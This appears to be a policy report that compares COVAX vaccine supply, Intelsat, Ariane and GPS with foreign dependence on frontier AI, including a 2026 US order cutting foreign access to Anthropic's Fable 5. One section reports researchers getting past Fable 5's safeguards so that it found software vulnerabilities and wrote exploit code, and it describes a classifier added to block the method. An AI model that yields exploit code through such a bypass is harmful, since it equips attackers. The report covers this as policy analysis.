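The 92 subsidised economies received 833 million doses, not far below the 950 million that COVAX had planned for them. But two-thirds of the year's doses came in the last three months, including 309 million in December alone, according to Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). In June 2021, COVAX sent Africa 245,000 doses, as UN News reported in *COVID-19 vaccine shipments boost for Africa* (2021). That was fewer than one for every 4,000 people. High-income countries had fully vaccinated 10% of their people by 8 April 2021, and low-income countries reached that level eleven months later, on 13 March 2022, according to WHO's *The ACT-Accelerator* (2022).

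### Why the doses came late

By December 2020, donors had pledged $2.4 billion to COVAX for the poorer countries but had paid only $400 million, and Gavi's rules required Gavi to have the money before it signed a binding order. COVAX had by then signed agreements with only two manufacturers, for 370 million doses. WHO says that slow financing put the programme at the back of the queue. Cooper and colleagues are less sure, because some senior insiders told them that lack of cash had never delayed a finished deal, and because COVAX did not reach large agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson until months after it had substantial funds.

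More money might not have helped, because rich countries had already bought much of the early supply. By August 2020, COVAX had an agreement with one manufacturer, while the US government had contracts with at least six developers for 800 million doses. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. Everyone interviewed for *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of how drug companies dealt with COVAX, identified these separate deals as the main obstacle. The independent group that checked COVAX's allocations complained that rich nations had largely sidestepped the scheme and hoarded doses, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021).

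Rich countries also paid more. Pfizer's vaccine cost them an average of $20.85 a dose, while COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for the poorer countries. A manufacturer with too few doses therefore had a reason to supply the rich countries first. No company has admitted doing this, and the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, so COVAX could do little when shipments were late.

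COVAX's biggest sudden loss of doses came from India. In 2020 Gavi used Gates Foundation money to pay the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, $300 million in advance to build extra capacity for the subsidised countries. In April 2021, during a deadly wave of infections, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. This left COVAX 90 million doses short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. By October the Institute had supplied about 867 million doses to India's own programme, nearly five times what COVAX had committed to India. The investment still saved lives, since India was one of the 92 subsidised economies. But the Indian government had authority over the factory and decided who got the vaccine, so countries in Africa had to wait.

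The halt did so much damage because COVAX had few other suppliers. For the first five months of 2021, it expected 64% of its doses from the Serum Institute, 30% from AstraZeneca and 6% from Pfizer. The Institute made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, so 94% of the supply depended on a single design. Cooper and colleagues still consider this a reasonable choice, because the Institute was cheap and experienced and perhaps nobody else could have supplied as much so early. Between May and July, COVAX signed agreements with six more companies, but the WHO had not yet approved some of their vaccines, and Moderna offered only small volumes that year.

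Donations filled much of the gap and made up about half of what COVAX delivered in 2021. The largest source was an American arrangement with Pfizer, which eventually covered a billion doses. COVAX's designers had deliberately left donations out of the plan, so its staff had to invent procedures, and each donation needed an agreement between Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer. Some doses arrived so close to their expiry date that countries refused them or couldn't use them in time. In UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022*, COVAX's partners asked donors for larger, more predictable volumes with longer shelf lives. According to *COVID-19 Vaccination in the WHO African Region*, 35 of the 46 countries that received vaccines reported that some had expired. Late donations were one reason, but many countries also lacked refrigerators, health workers or people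 who wanted the vaccine.

### What COVAX did deliver

Poor countries have usually waited years for new vaccines, but COVAX's first shipment abroad reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating its public. COVAX supplied 79% of the doses that arrived in low-income countries in 2021. Interviewees in the Democratic Republic of the Congo told Cooper and colleagues that vaccination there couldn't have started without COVAX. By early 2023, COVAX had delivered 1.9 billion doses, including 1.7 billion to the world's poorest countries.

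The number of lives COVAX saved is harder to estimate. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2022 modelling study in which Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 7.4 million of the 17.9 million deaths that the 92 subsidised economies would otherwise have had in 2021. That figure covers vaccines from every source, and India got most of its doses from its own manufacturers. COVAX probably accounted for a substantial share of the deaths prevented in the poorest countries, but Watson and colleagues didn't estimate that share.

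Some people also went unvaccinated for reasons other than COVAX's shortfalls. By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered enough doses for 22% of people in low-income countries to have at least one, but only 9% had received one.

### From buying vaccines to making them

African governments could also buy vaccines through the African Union's purchasing body, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, and COVAX's delays increased their interest in it. But the trust was competing for the same scarce supply. It provided only 7% of the 341 million doses that reached WHO's African Region in 2021, while COVAX provided 59%, according to *Progress with COVID-19 vaccination in the WHO African Region in 2021*.

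In the longer term, African states aimed to make more of their own vaccines. Africa had been importing about 99% of its vaccines. In April 2021, the month India halted vaccine exports, the African Union set a goal for the continent to make 60% of its vaccines by 2040.

Patents were one obstacle, and in October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that governments waive them for COVID-19 vaccines. More than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal. COVAX took no firm position on it, according to *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*. A waiver alone would probably have produced few doses. Cooper and colleagues argue that a new manufacturer also needs the original developer's methods, and that almost every company capable of using them was already making COVID-19 vaccines.

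Brazil had most of what it needed to make vaccines. In June 2020 its government agreed with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac that two Brazilian public institutes would make their vaccines. One of the institutes, Fiocruz, first put imported vaccine into vials and later learned to make the active ingredient. The government invested around $350 million, the institutes already had suitable laboratories, and the national vaccination programme wanted the doses. By the end of 2021, these agreements had supplied 55% of Brazil's vaccine and COVAX had supplied 3%.

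In 2021 WHO and its partners put Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, at the centre of a programme to develop an mRNA vaccine, the type that Pfizer and Moderna make, and to teach manufacturers in other poorer countries how to produce it. Moderna would not share its methods, so Afrigen's scientists worked from published information. By early 2022 they had made a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine, but demand for COVID-19 vaccines was already falling, and the programme turned to other diseases.

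Aspen, a much larger South African company, already had a factory filling vials with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and in 2022 it got a licence to sell the vaccine under its own brand. Nobody ordered any, so the capacity went unused. COVAX had entered 2022 with far more vaccine than countries wanted, partly because it had accepted so many donations, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). Those donations relieved Africa's shortage, but they probably also helped to leave Aspen without buyers.

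In April 2024, Moderna said it was reconsidering its plan to build a $500 million vaccine factory in Kenya, as Fierce Pharma reported in *African vaccine manufacturing initiative aims to provide $1B to local firms*. Moderna had received no orders for Africa since 2022.

Gavi launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator in June 2024 to make African vaccines easier to sell. The accelerator can spend up to $1.2 billion over ten years. According to Gavi's *What is the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)?*, a manufacturer receives a lump sum after its vaccine obtains WHO prequalification, which lets UN agencies buy it, and then a bonus for each eligible dose it delivers.

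The rules are also meant to ensure that the money pays for real manufacturing in Africa. Under terms prepared for its July 2026 board meeting, Gavi (2026) would pay for vaccines made entirely on the continent. It would pay for vaccines that are merely put into vials there only if the company that holds the WHO approval controls the plant. A factory that fills vials under contract for a foreign owner would not qualify.

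Gavi's board paper *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)* lists 13 technology transfer agreements and forecasts WHO approval for three African manufacturers within five years. Regulatory delays had pushed the first payments into 2026, and Gavi planned smaller near-term purchases. In May 2026, Gavi (2026) proposed spending another $189 million, partly to buy up to 70 million doses from new manufacturers. In July, Semafor's *Africa’s vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reported that the first payment was still due later that year. Five years after the African Union set its goal, the Accelerator had encouraged many agreements but had not yet paid for any doses. Some African factories make vaccines, such as one in Senegal that has long produced yellow fever vaccine, but the continent remains far from the African Union's 60% goal.

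### Doses, factories and models

A joint AGI project could copy a model's weights for Calder at almost no cost, without leaving any other country with less of the model. In this respect a model is more like a physics result than a vaccine. But running it takes chips, which can be scarce, as vaccine doses were.

Suppose the project's chips can answer 1 billion requests a day, and in a crisis the core states want to send 900 million and the outer tier 300 million. If the core serves itself first, the outer tier gets 100 million answers, a third of what it needs. If everyone accepts the same percentage cut, the outer tier gets 250 million. Rich countries' behaviour in 2021 suggests that a core would serve itself first, whatever it had said about fairness beforehand.

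The core might have even less reason to share than rich countries had in the pandemic. Vaccinating people abroad could slow the virus and the appearance of new variants, which helped everyone, whereas an AI service that makes Calder's companies more productive may take business away from companies in the core. A cut-off would also do harm sooner, because a clinic that relies on an API loses the service the same day, while vaccinated people keep some protection after deliveries stop. Most computing shortages would be easier to live with than a vaccine shortage, though. A tax office can run its requests overnight or use a smaller model, but a patient on a ward where the virus is already spreading can't wait for a vaccine or make do with less of it.

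The Serum Institute's case shows the risk of paying for capacity in another country. If Calder paid for a tenth of a data centre in a core state, that state's government could still order the operator to serve domestic users first. Calder's contract might entitle it to a refund, but it would still be without the AI it needs to diagnose patients.

If Calder built the data centre at home instead, it might end up in Aspen's position. At 1,000 consultations a day, API access would cost its clinics far less than their own chips, so a health ministry with a tight budget would keep buying from the core, just as African governments had little reason to order from Aspen when they could get donated doses. The domestic data centre would need customers who agreed to pay more in ordinary years to keep it available for a bad one. It would also depend on replacement chips from abroad, as a vaccine factory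 depends on imported ingredients.

The comparison is weakest on know-how. Afrigen had to work out how to make Moderna's vaccine before it could produce any, whereas a state with enough chips can run a model from its weights without knowing how to make one. A copy of the weights is therefore much more useful to a state deciding whether to accept access or build its own model than a patent waiver was to a country without vaccine factories. The state would need comparable know-how only when it tried to make the next model itself.

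African manufacturers were getting ready to sell COVID-19 vaccines just as people stopped wanting them. Demand for AI is unlikely to disappear like that, so a national supplier that started late could still find customers. But the core's models would keep improving while the supplier learned to run an old one.

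## When did users of US-controlled space systems build their own?

African governments turned to making vaccines after deliveries failed. Western European governments disliked the terms on which the United States offered satellites and rockets, so they began building their own while it was still willing to provide both. The table compares three American-led systems that other countries used. Intelsat was the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. NASA, the US space agency, launched other countries' satellites on American rockets. GPS is the US military's navigation system.

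| | Intelsat | American rockets | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users received | Satellite links, a return on investment, some contracts | Launches for a fee | Free signals giving position and time |
| What they did not control | Most of the votes, daily management | Which satellites NASA would launch, and for what use | The signals' accuracy and availability |
| What prompted a change | A duty to renegotiate, and anger over votes and contracts | Limits on commercial use, and the failure of Europe's own rocket | Fear of losing the signals, and hopes for European industry |
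| What independence cost | Over two years of talks; for France and West Germany, also a satellite project that tripled in price | Over six years of work on a new rocket, mostly at French expense | Roughly €10 billion and an eight-year delay |

### An American company with most of the votes

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States could have built the system alone. But the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations.

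In 1964 the members signed interim agreements, which appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The preamble offered every state access to the system, but only states that invested would help to design, build and own it. A state that had only access could join the investors by paying, unlike a member of the outer tier of a joint AGI project.

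Each member's share of the costs was also its share of the ownership and the votes. The first shares followed forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic, so the heaviest users paid and owned the most. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. States that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore fall only to:

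61% × 0.83 = 50.6%

Comsat also managed the system. It recommended which satellites to buy, ran the tenders and signed the contracts. When the members' committee voted on a contract worth more than $500,000, Comsat cast most of the votes on its own recommendation.

The other members' one real protection was that, on 14 kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so Comsat needed at least one European partner. To prevent deadlock over the first satellites, the margin for several of these decisions fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, which those three countries could just supply. But Comsat could never decide such matters alone, however large its share. The fixed two-thirds threshold in the Intelsat for AGI draft would not stop a member with a large enough share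 from doing so.

### What members learned, and what they could do with it

Intelsat was supposed to spread its contracts among members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. European firms had little experience and at first won almost no contracts. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States got none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third. On the fourth they got between 28% and 37%.

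Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but only in Intelsat's own equipment, and the licence excluded rockets. A French company could improve a part for the next Intelsat satellite but got no right to use it in a French satellite. A similar licence in an AI project could let Calder, the fictional outer-tier state, study a model's methods to improve the project's models but not to train its own models.

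France and West Germany wanted more than this, and in 1967 they agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA thought they wanted their own system and also hoped to become credible bidders for Intelsat's contracts, and it saw some evidence that they had become credible bidders. The timing fits that view, although other members were also pressing Intelsat to buy less from American firms. By 1970 Symphonie's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and its first launch had slipped from 1969 to 1973. The delay was partly due to a rule that French and German firms must get equal amounts of work, because tasks had to be reassigned several times to comply.

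### A new bargain after nine years

The interim agreements required the members to negotiate permanent ones. Forethought describes this requirement as a concession the United States made in 1964 to get quick and favourable terms. Talks began in 1969, and members began signing the new agreements in August 1971. These took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. The interim agreements stayed in force until then, so nobody lost service.

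The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Intelsat took over management from Comsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. Each government got one vote in an assembly, while a smaller board with weighted votes supervised daily business. Members could also set up regional systems if they were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no "significant economic harm".

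European governments had considered threatening to build a rival in the early 1960s but knew they lacked the technology. By the end of the decade they had started work on Symphonie, and France was among the loudest supporters of regional systems. Their new skills probably strengthened their position. The treaty also mattered because it obliged the United States to hold the conference whether or not its partners could threaten to leave.

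The Soviet Union did not join. It had its own rockets and communications satellites, and because it made few international telephone calls, it would have had a very small vote in an organisation managed by an American company. In 1971 it and its allies founded Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote but remained small. The founding treaty, *Agreement on the Establishment of the "Intersputnik" International System* (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972), stresses sovereignty, equality and non-interference. The Soviet government presumably also wanted a network under its own influence.

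### The conditions on launching Symphonie

France and West Germany could build a satellite but not yet put one into orbit, so in 1968 they asked NASA for two launches for their Symphonie satellite project. NASA agreed, for a fee, on the condition that Symphonie was experimental and that any later use complied with Intelsat's rules. The two governments took this as a refusal to launch a working commercial system and decided to wait for Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together.

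The US government wanted to protect Intelsat from competitors. In a November 1968 memorandum, now at the US National Archives, an American official warned against helping Canada launch a satellite wholly outside Intelsat, because the United States would then have no way to refuse the Europeans.

American promises also changed. In October 1970 a senior State Department official told European negotiators that the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding. The Europeans took this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to vote against the satellite to block a launch. Four months later the same official wrote that two-thirds would have to vote for it. If all 77 members voted, the support Europe needed had risen from 26 votes to 52. An American account of the talks, published by the State Department, calls the earlier discussion "entirely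 hypothetical".

The version of Europa meant for Symphonie failed on its first launch, and Europa's sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany had to return to NASA. *Le programme Symphonie* (2014), a history from the French space agency CNES, describes the contract NASA offered on 29 June 1973. Article XVI required the French government to promise that the satellites were experimental and that it would not use them for certain services, particularly commercial ones. The Germans were willing to sign and renegotiate later, but the French refused.

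The three governments settled the matter a year later by exchanging diplomatic notes on 21 and 24 June (US State Department, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, 1974). France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever used it commercially. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. By 1984, 34 countries had used them, for instance to test educational television in Africa.

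### Did the conditions cause Ariane?

On 31 July 1973, a month after NASA's offer, ministers from ten European countries approved a new rocket, later named Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, an account by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces the programme to the American conditions. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, also thought that Ariane would never have won approval if the United States had simply sold the two launches.

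Historians generally agree that the conditions helped Ariane's supporters, but they disagree about how much. European countries had been developing Europa since 1964, before Symphonie existed, so the conditions can't explain why they first wanted a rocket. Venditti (2019) emphasises that European countries had to pool their resources to compete in a market that American firms dominated, and that scientists and engineers shaped the choices open to ministers. The July 1973 vote was also a trade in which West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain got a satellite for ships. West Germany had stopped supporting a European rocket after Europa's failure and might not have agreed to Ariane without something in return. The American conditions look more like the French government's best argument for Ariane than the only cause of it.

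Europe had also turned down NASA's invitation to take a large part in developing the shuttle. NASA expected it to pay at least 10% of the cost, or about $1 billion over ten years. That was roughly the cost of developing a European rocket, and Europe could not afford both. NASA's administrator had hoped the invitation would persuade Europe to give up its rocket programme.

Ariane first flew in December 1979, after France had paid more than 60% of the development costs. According to Swope and Songer's *What Can We Learn from Ariane for Future Space Partnerships?* (2024), Ariane rockets went on to dominate the commercial launch market for 25 years, though critics had called Ariane unnecessary and expensive. Ariane also benefited from luck. In *ESA Nations Ask What Comes After Ariane*, written in the 1980s, Marsh expected it to be the West's main rocket for the next two years, largely because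 the shuttle was in trouble.

Europe later lost this independence for a time. Schaefer (2026) reports in *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* that Europe had no rockets of its own available between 2023 and 2024 and relied on the United States. A state that builds its own system has to keep paying for new versions.

### Free signals from a foreign military

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver calculates its own position from how long the signals from at least four satellites took to arrive. Anyone can use the civilian signals without paying or registering. Banks, telephone networks and power companies also use them to synchronise their clocks.

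Until May 2000, the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signals, which limited their accuracy to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice, and the newest satellites can't add these errors. But the United States kept the ability to deny the signals within a region, for example by jamming them.

GPS users are harder to cut off individually than a state with API access to an AI model. GPS satellites broadcast to every receiver in range, so the United States could not cut off Calder's civilian receivers without affecting others nearby. The owner of a model could refuse every request from Calder without its neighbours noticing.

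European governments still disliked relying on a foreign military that owed them no service, and they wanted their own companies to make satellites and receivers. In 2001 President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, the planned European system, Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States. The Pentagon objected that Galileo's signals might overlap with a new military GPS signal, in which case American forces could not jam Galileo without also disrupting their own signal. In 2004 the European Union agreed to change Galileo's signal design. It would control the system, but the United States could still jam it in a war.

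Galileo was supposed to start in 2008 and cost a little over €3 billion, with private companies paying much of it. Talks with those companies collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the funding. The first services began in December 2016, and by 2020 the cost had reached roughly €10 billion. In July 2019, Galileo failed for nearly a week, and its users had to fall back on GPS. Most new phones can receive both systems, which makes each a backup for the other. Galileo has also relied on the American company SpaceX to launch some of its satellites, according to CSIS's *Strategic Ambition vs Structural Dependency*.

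### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Most countries never built an alternative to any of these systems. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, and most countries still buy launches from others. The states that built their own systems, including Russia and China in navigation, already had large aerospace industries and governments willing to pay for years before they got anything useful. Britain also had the industry, but in the 1960s it preferred to rely on American rockets because it expected the Europa rocket to be obsolete and overpriced. Because these cases are famous, they may make independence look easier than it was.

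A frontier AI model would be harder to catch up with. Ariane took more than six years to reach its first flight, but the orbit it had to reach didn't change during that time. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run grows fivefold each year, which would make it more than 15,000 times bigger in six years. Growth may well slow before then, but the frontier would still advance while a latecomer tried to catch up.

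The cost is harder to compare. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, which is less than Galileo cost, but that figure covers one run and not a whole programme. Forethought expects a $1 trillion run by the end of the decade, which would cost about a hundred times as much as Galileo. Europe could probably afford a programme based on the lower figure, but at the higher one even a group of rich states might have to join someone else's project.

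Being first could also matter more with AGI than with satellite navigation. An AGI that could do AI research might help its owners build the next model faster than outsiders could build their first. GPS did not help the United States invent a successor to GPS, and Galileo was useful even though it arrived two decades later.

Some allies may nevertheless have more bargaining power than they had over satellites. Forethought notes that the United States depends more on its allies to develop AGI than it did to develop communications satellites. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that produce advanced chips and could demand better terms in return for supplying them, but Calder has nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

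Calder would therefore depend more on a duty to renegotiate and on the date set for it. Intelsat's members waited nine years for a fairer agreement but could use the satellites in the meantime. If talks in an AGI project took as long, its core members might no longer need the other members' money, chips or consent by the end.

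## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners its newest models, and the service ended within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic's customers had no protection like that of Intelsat's members, who could keep using the satellites while they argued about the terms.

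### Less than ninety minutes to comply

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to some members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend against cyber attacks. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

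Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials about the research, according to Gizmodo. In the government's account, which Rozenshtein takes from former White House AI adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

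At 5:21 pm in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes (2026) reported, from a copy seen by Bloomberg, that until further notice Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

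Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but did not explain what those users would do with them. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of this.

Anthropic replied publicly the same day. It described the method as little more than asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if every company had to withdraw models over such narrow weaknesses, almost all new frontier releases would stop.

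Anthropic later tested this defence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could produce code to exploit one of them. If so, the order was denying Chinese intelligence a capability that a Chinese model already had. Sacks described the danger as far more serious and compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Most of the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the answer, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

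In March, before the order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a separate dispute about military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. This makes it hard to tell how much of the order was about security and how much was about Anthropic.

In either case, the foreign customers had done nothing to cause the cutoff. Calder, the fictional outer-tier country, could have met every condition for good standing under Intelsat for AGI and still lost Fable 5 because of one American company's test and another's quarrel with the US government.

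### The return of service

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. About 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

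The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those too. Fortune (2026) dated the restrictions to two weeks before service returned, while *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) dated them to about three weeks before.

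| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, about 100 in all |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

Before Fable returned, Anthropic made one visible change to it, adding a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) trained to recognise the method in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that method more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a software company in Calder would have got back a slightly less useful product.

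Anthropic also made promises to the US government. Frenkel and Swanson, who reported on the 30 June letter for The New York Times, list three: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on rules for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own, longer list includes early access to important new models, staff to help government testers, and computing time for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, so not all of it was promised in exchange for ending the controls.

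Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed, so another order could come even if Anthropic keeps its promises. Its foreign customers have even less control, since the published terms give them no right to advance notice or a hearing before another order.

### Did anything leave the country?

Suppose a nurse in Calder describes a patient's symptoms to an assistant that runs on Fable 5. The model sends back a few paragraphs of text from the United States, where its weights remain. Export law developed to control goods, software and technical information that move from one country to another. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that only access to the model's abilities crosses the border in this case.

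Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions he cited. One deals with military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order covered everyone except US citizens and lawful residents, as well as organisations incorporated abroad, so it would have applied to Calder's health ministry. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it.

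Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be treating as the export. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law most easily because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a rule about them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The second is the model's answers. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyber attack but not advice about a fever. The third and broadest is any use of the model. The order could cover the nurse in Calder only under this reading.

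The Harvard essay casts doubt on this reading of the law. For a foreigner inside the United States, the rules apply only if technology is "released" to that person. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights, design or source code. The essay also rejects the theory about dangerous answers, because Lutnick's letter named the two models and not any category of output.

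The government could respond that users can distil a model from its answers. The essay compares this with reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and computers run object code, which is much harder to interpret. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker if distilling a model is much cheaper and more useful than reconstructing a program, which it may be. Still, a company that copies Fable through millions of requests is doing something very different from a nurse who asks about one patient.

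Congress has also acted as though the law had a gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use. But it also shows that Calder would gain little from winning the legal argument, because Congress could change the law if a court decided that using a model was not an export.

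No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government can try the same kind of order again. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which another law protects from some controls. Service returned eight days after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records.

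### China's opposite rule

In October 2026, China proposed controls that treat using a model very differently from possessing it. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites, apps and other online services. Technology that is already public, such as technology a company has released as open source, would also be exempt.

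China's draft controls would ban the export of some technologies altogether, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could apply for permission to export others. The government took comments on the draft until 15 November and required companies to register certain transfers in the meantime. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites an account linked to Chinese state television.

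If both governments applied their rules to the same model, Calder's clinics would lose API access under the American order but keep it under the Chinese draft. The draft could instead stop Calder from getting a copy of a restricted model for its own data centre. China would be allowing the kind of access it could most easily end later.

The exemption for APIs may not last, either. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. A second supplier in China would have helped Calder in June 2026, because the American order did not affect it, but the Chinese government could also restrict access.

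### The allies' wait for Mythos

Foreign governments had been asking for Mythos since the spring. In April, Anthropic withheld the first version, Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Techzine, Anthropic shared the model for defensive use only with more than forty organisations in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even CISA, the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, didn't have Mythos, although other American agencies did.

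*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain was one of the few foreign countries that could evaluate the model early. Its AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office talked to Anthropic but didn't get access, IAPP reported. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups warned the Commission that EU cybersecurity rules weren't ready for such models.

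Anthropic then agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use Mythos securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Lutnick's order arrived while they were negotiating.

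ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, 101 days after the Bloomberg report. The export controls were in force for 18 of those days, so they can directly explain less than a fifth of the wait. They may have caused further delay, because on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. But the talks over secure access had started before the order and might have taken months anyway.

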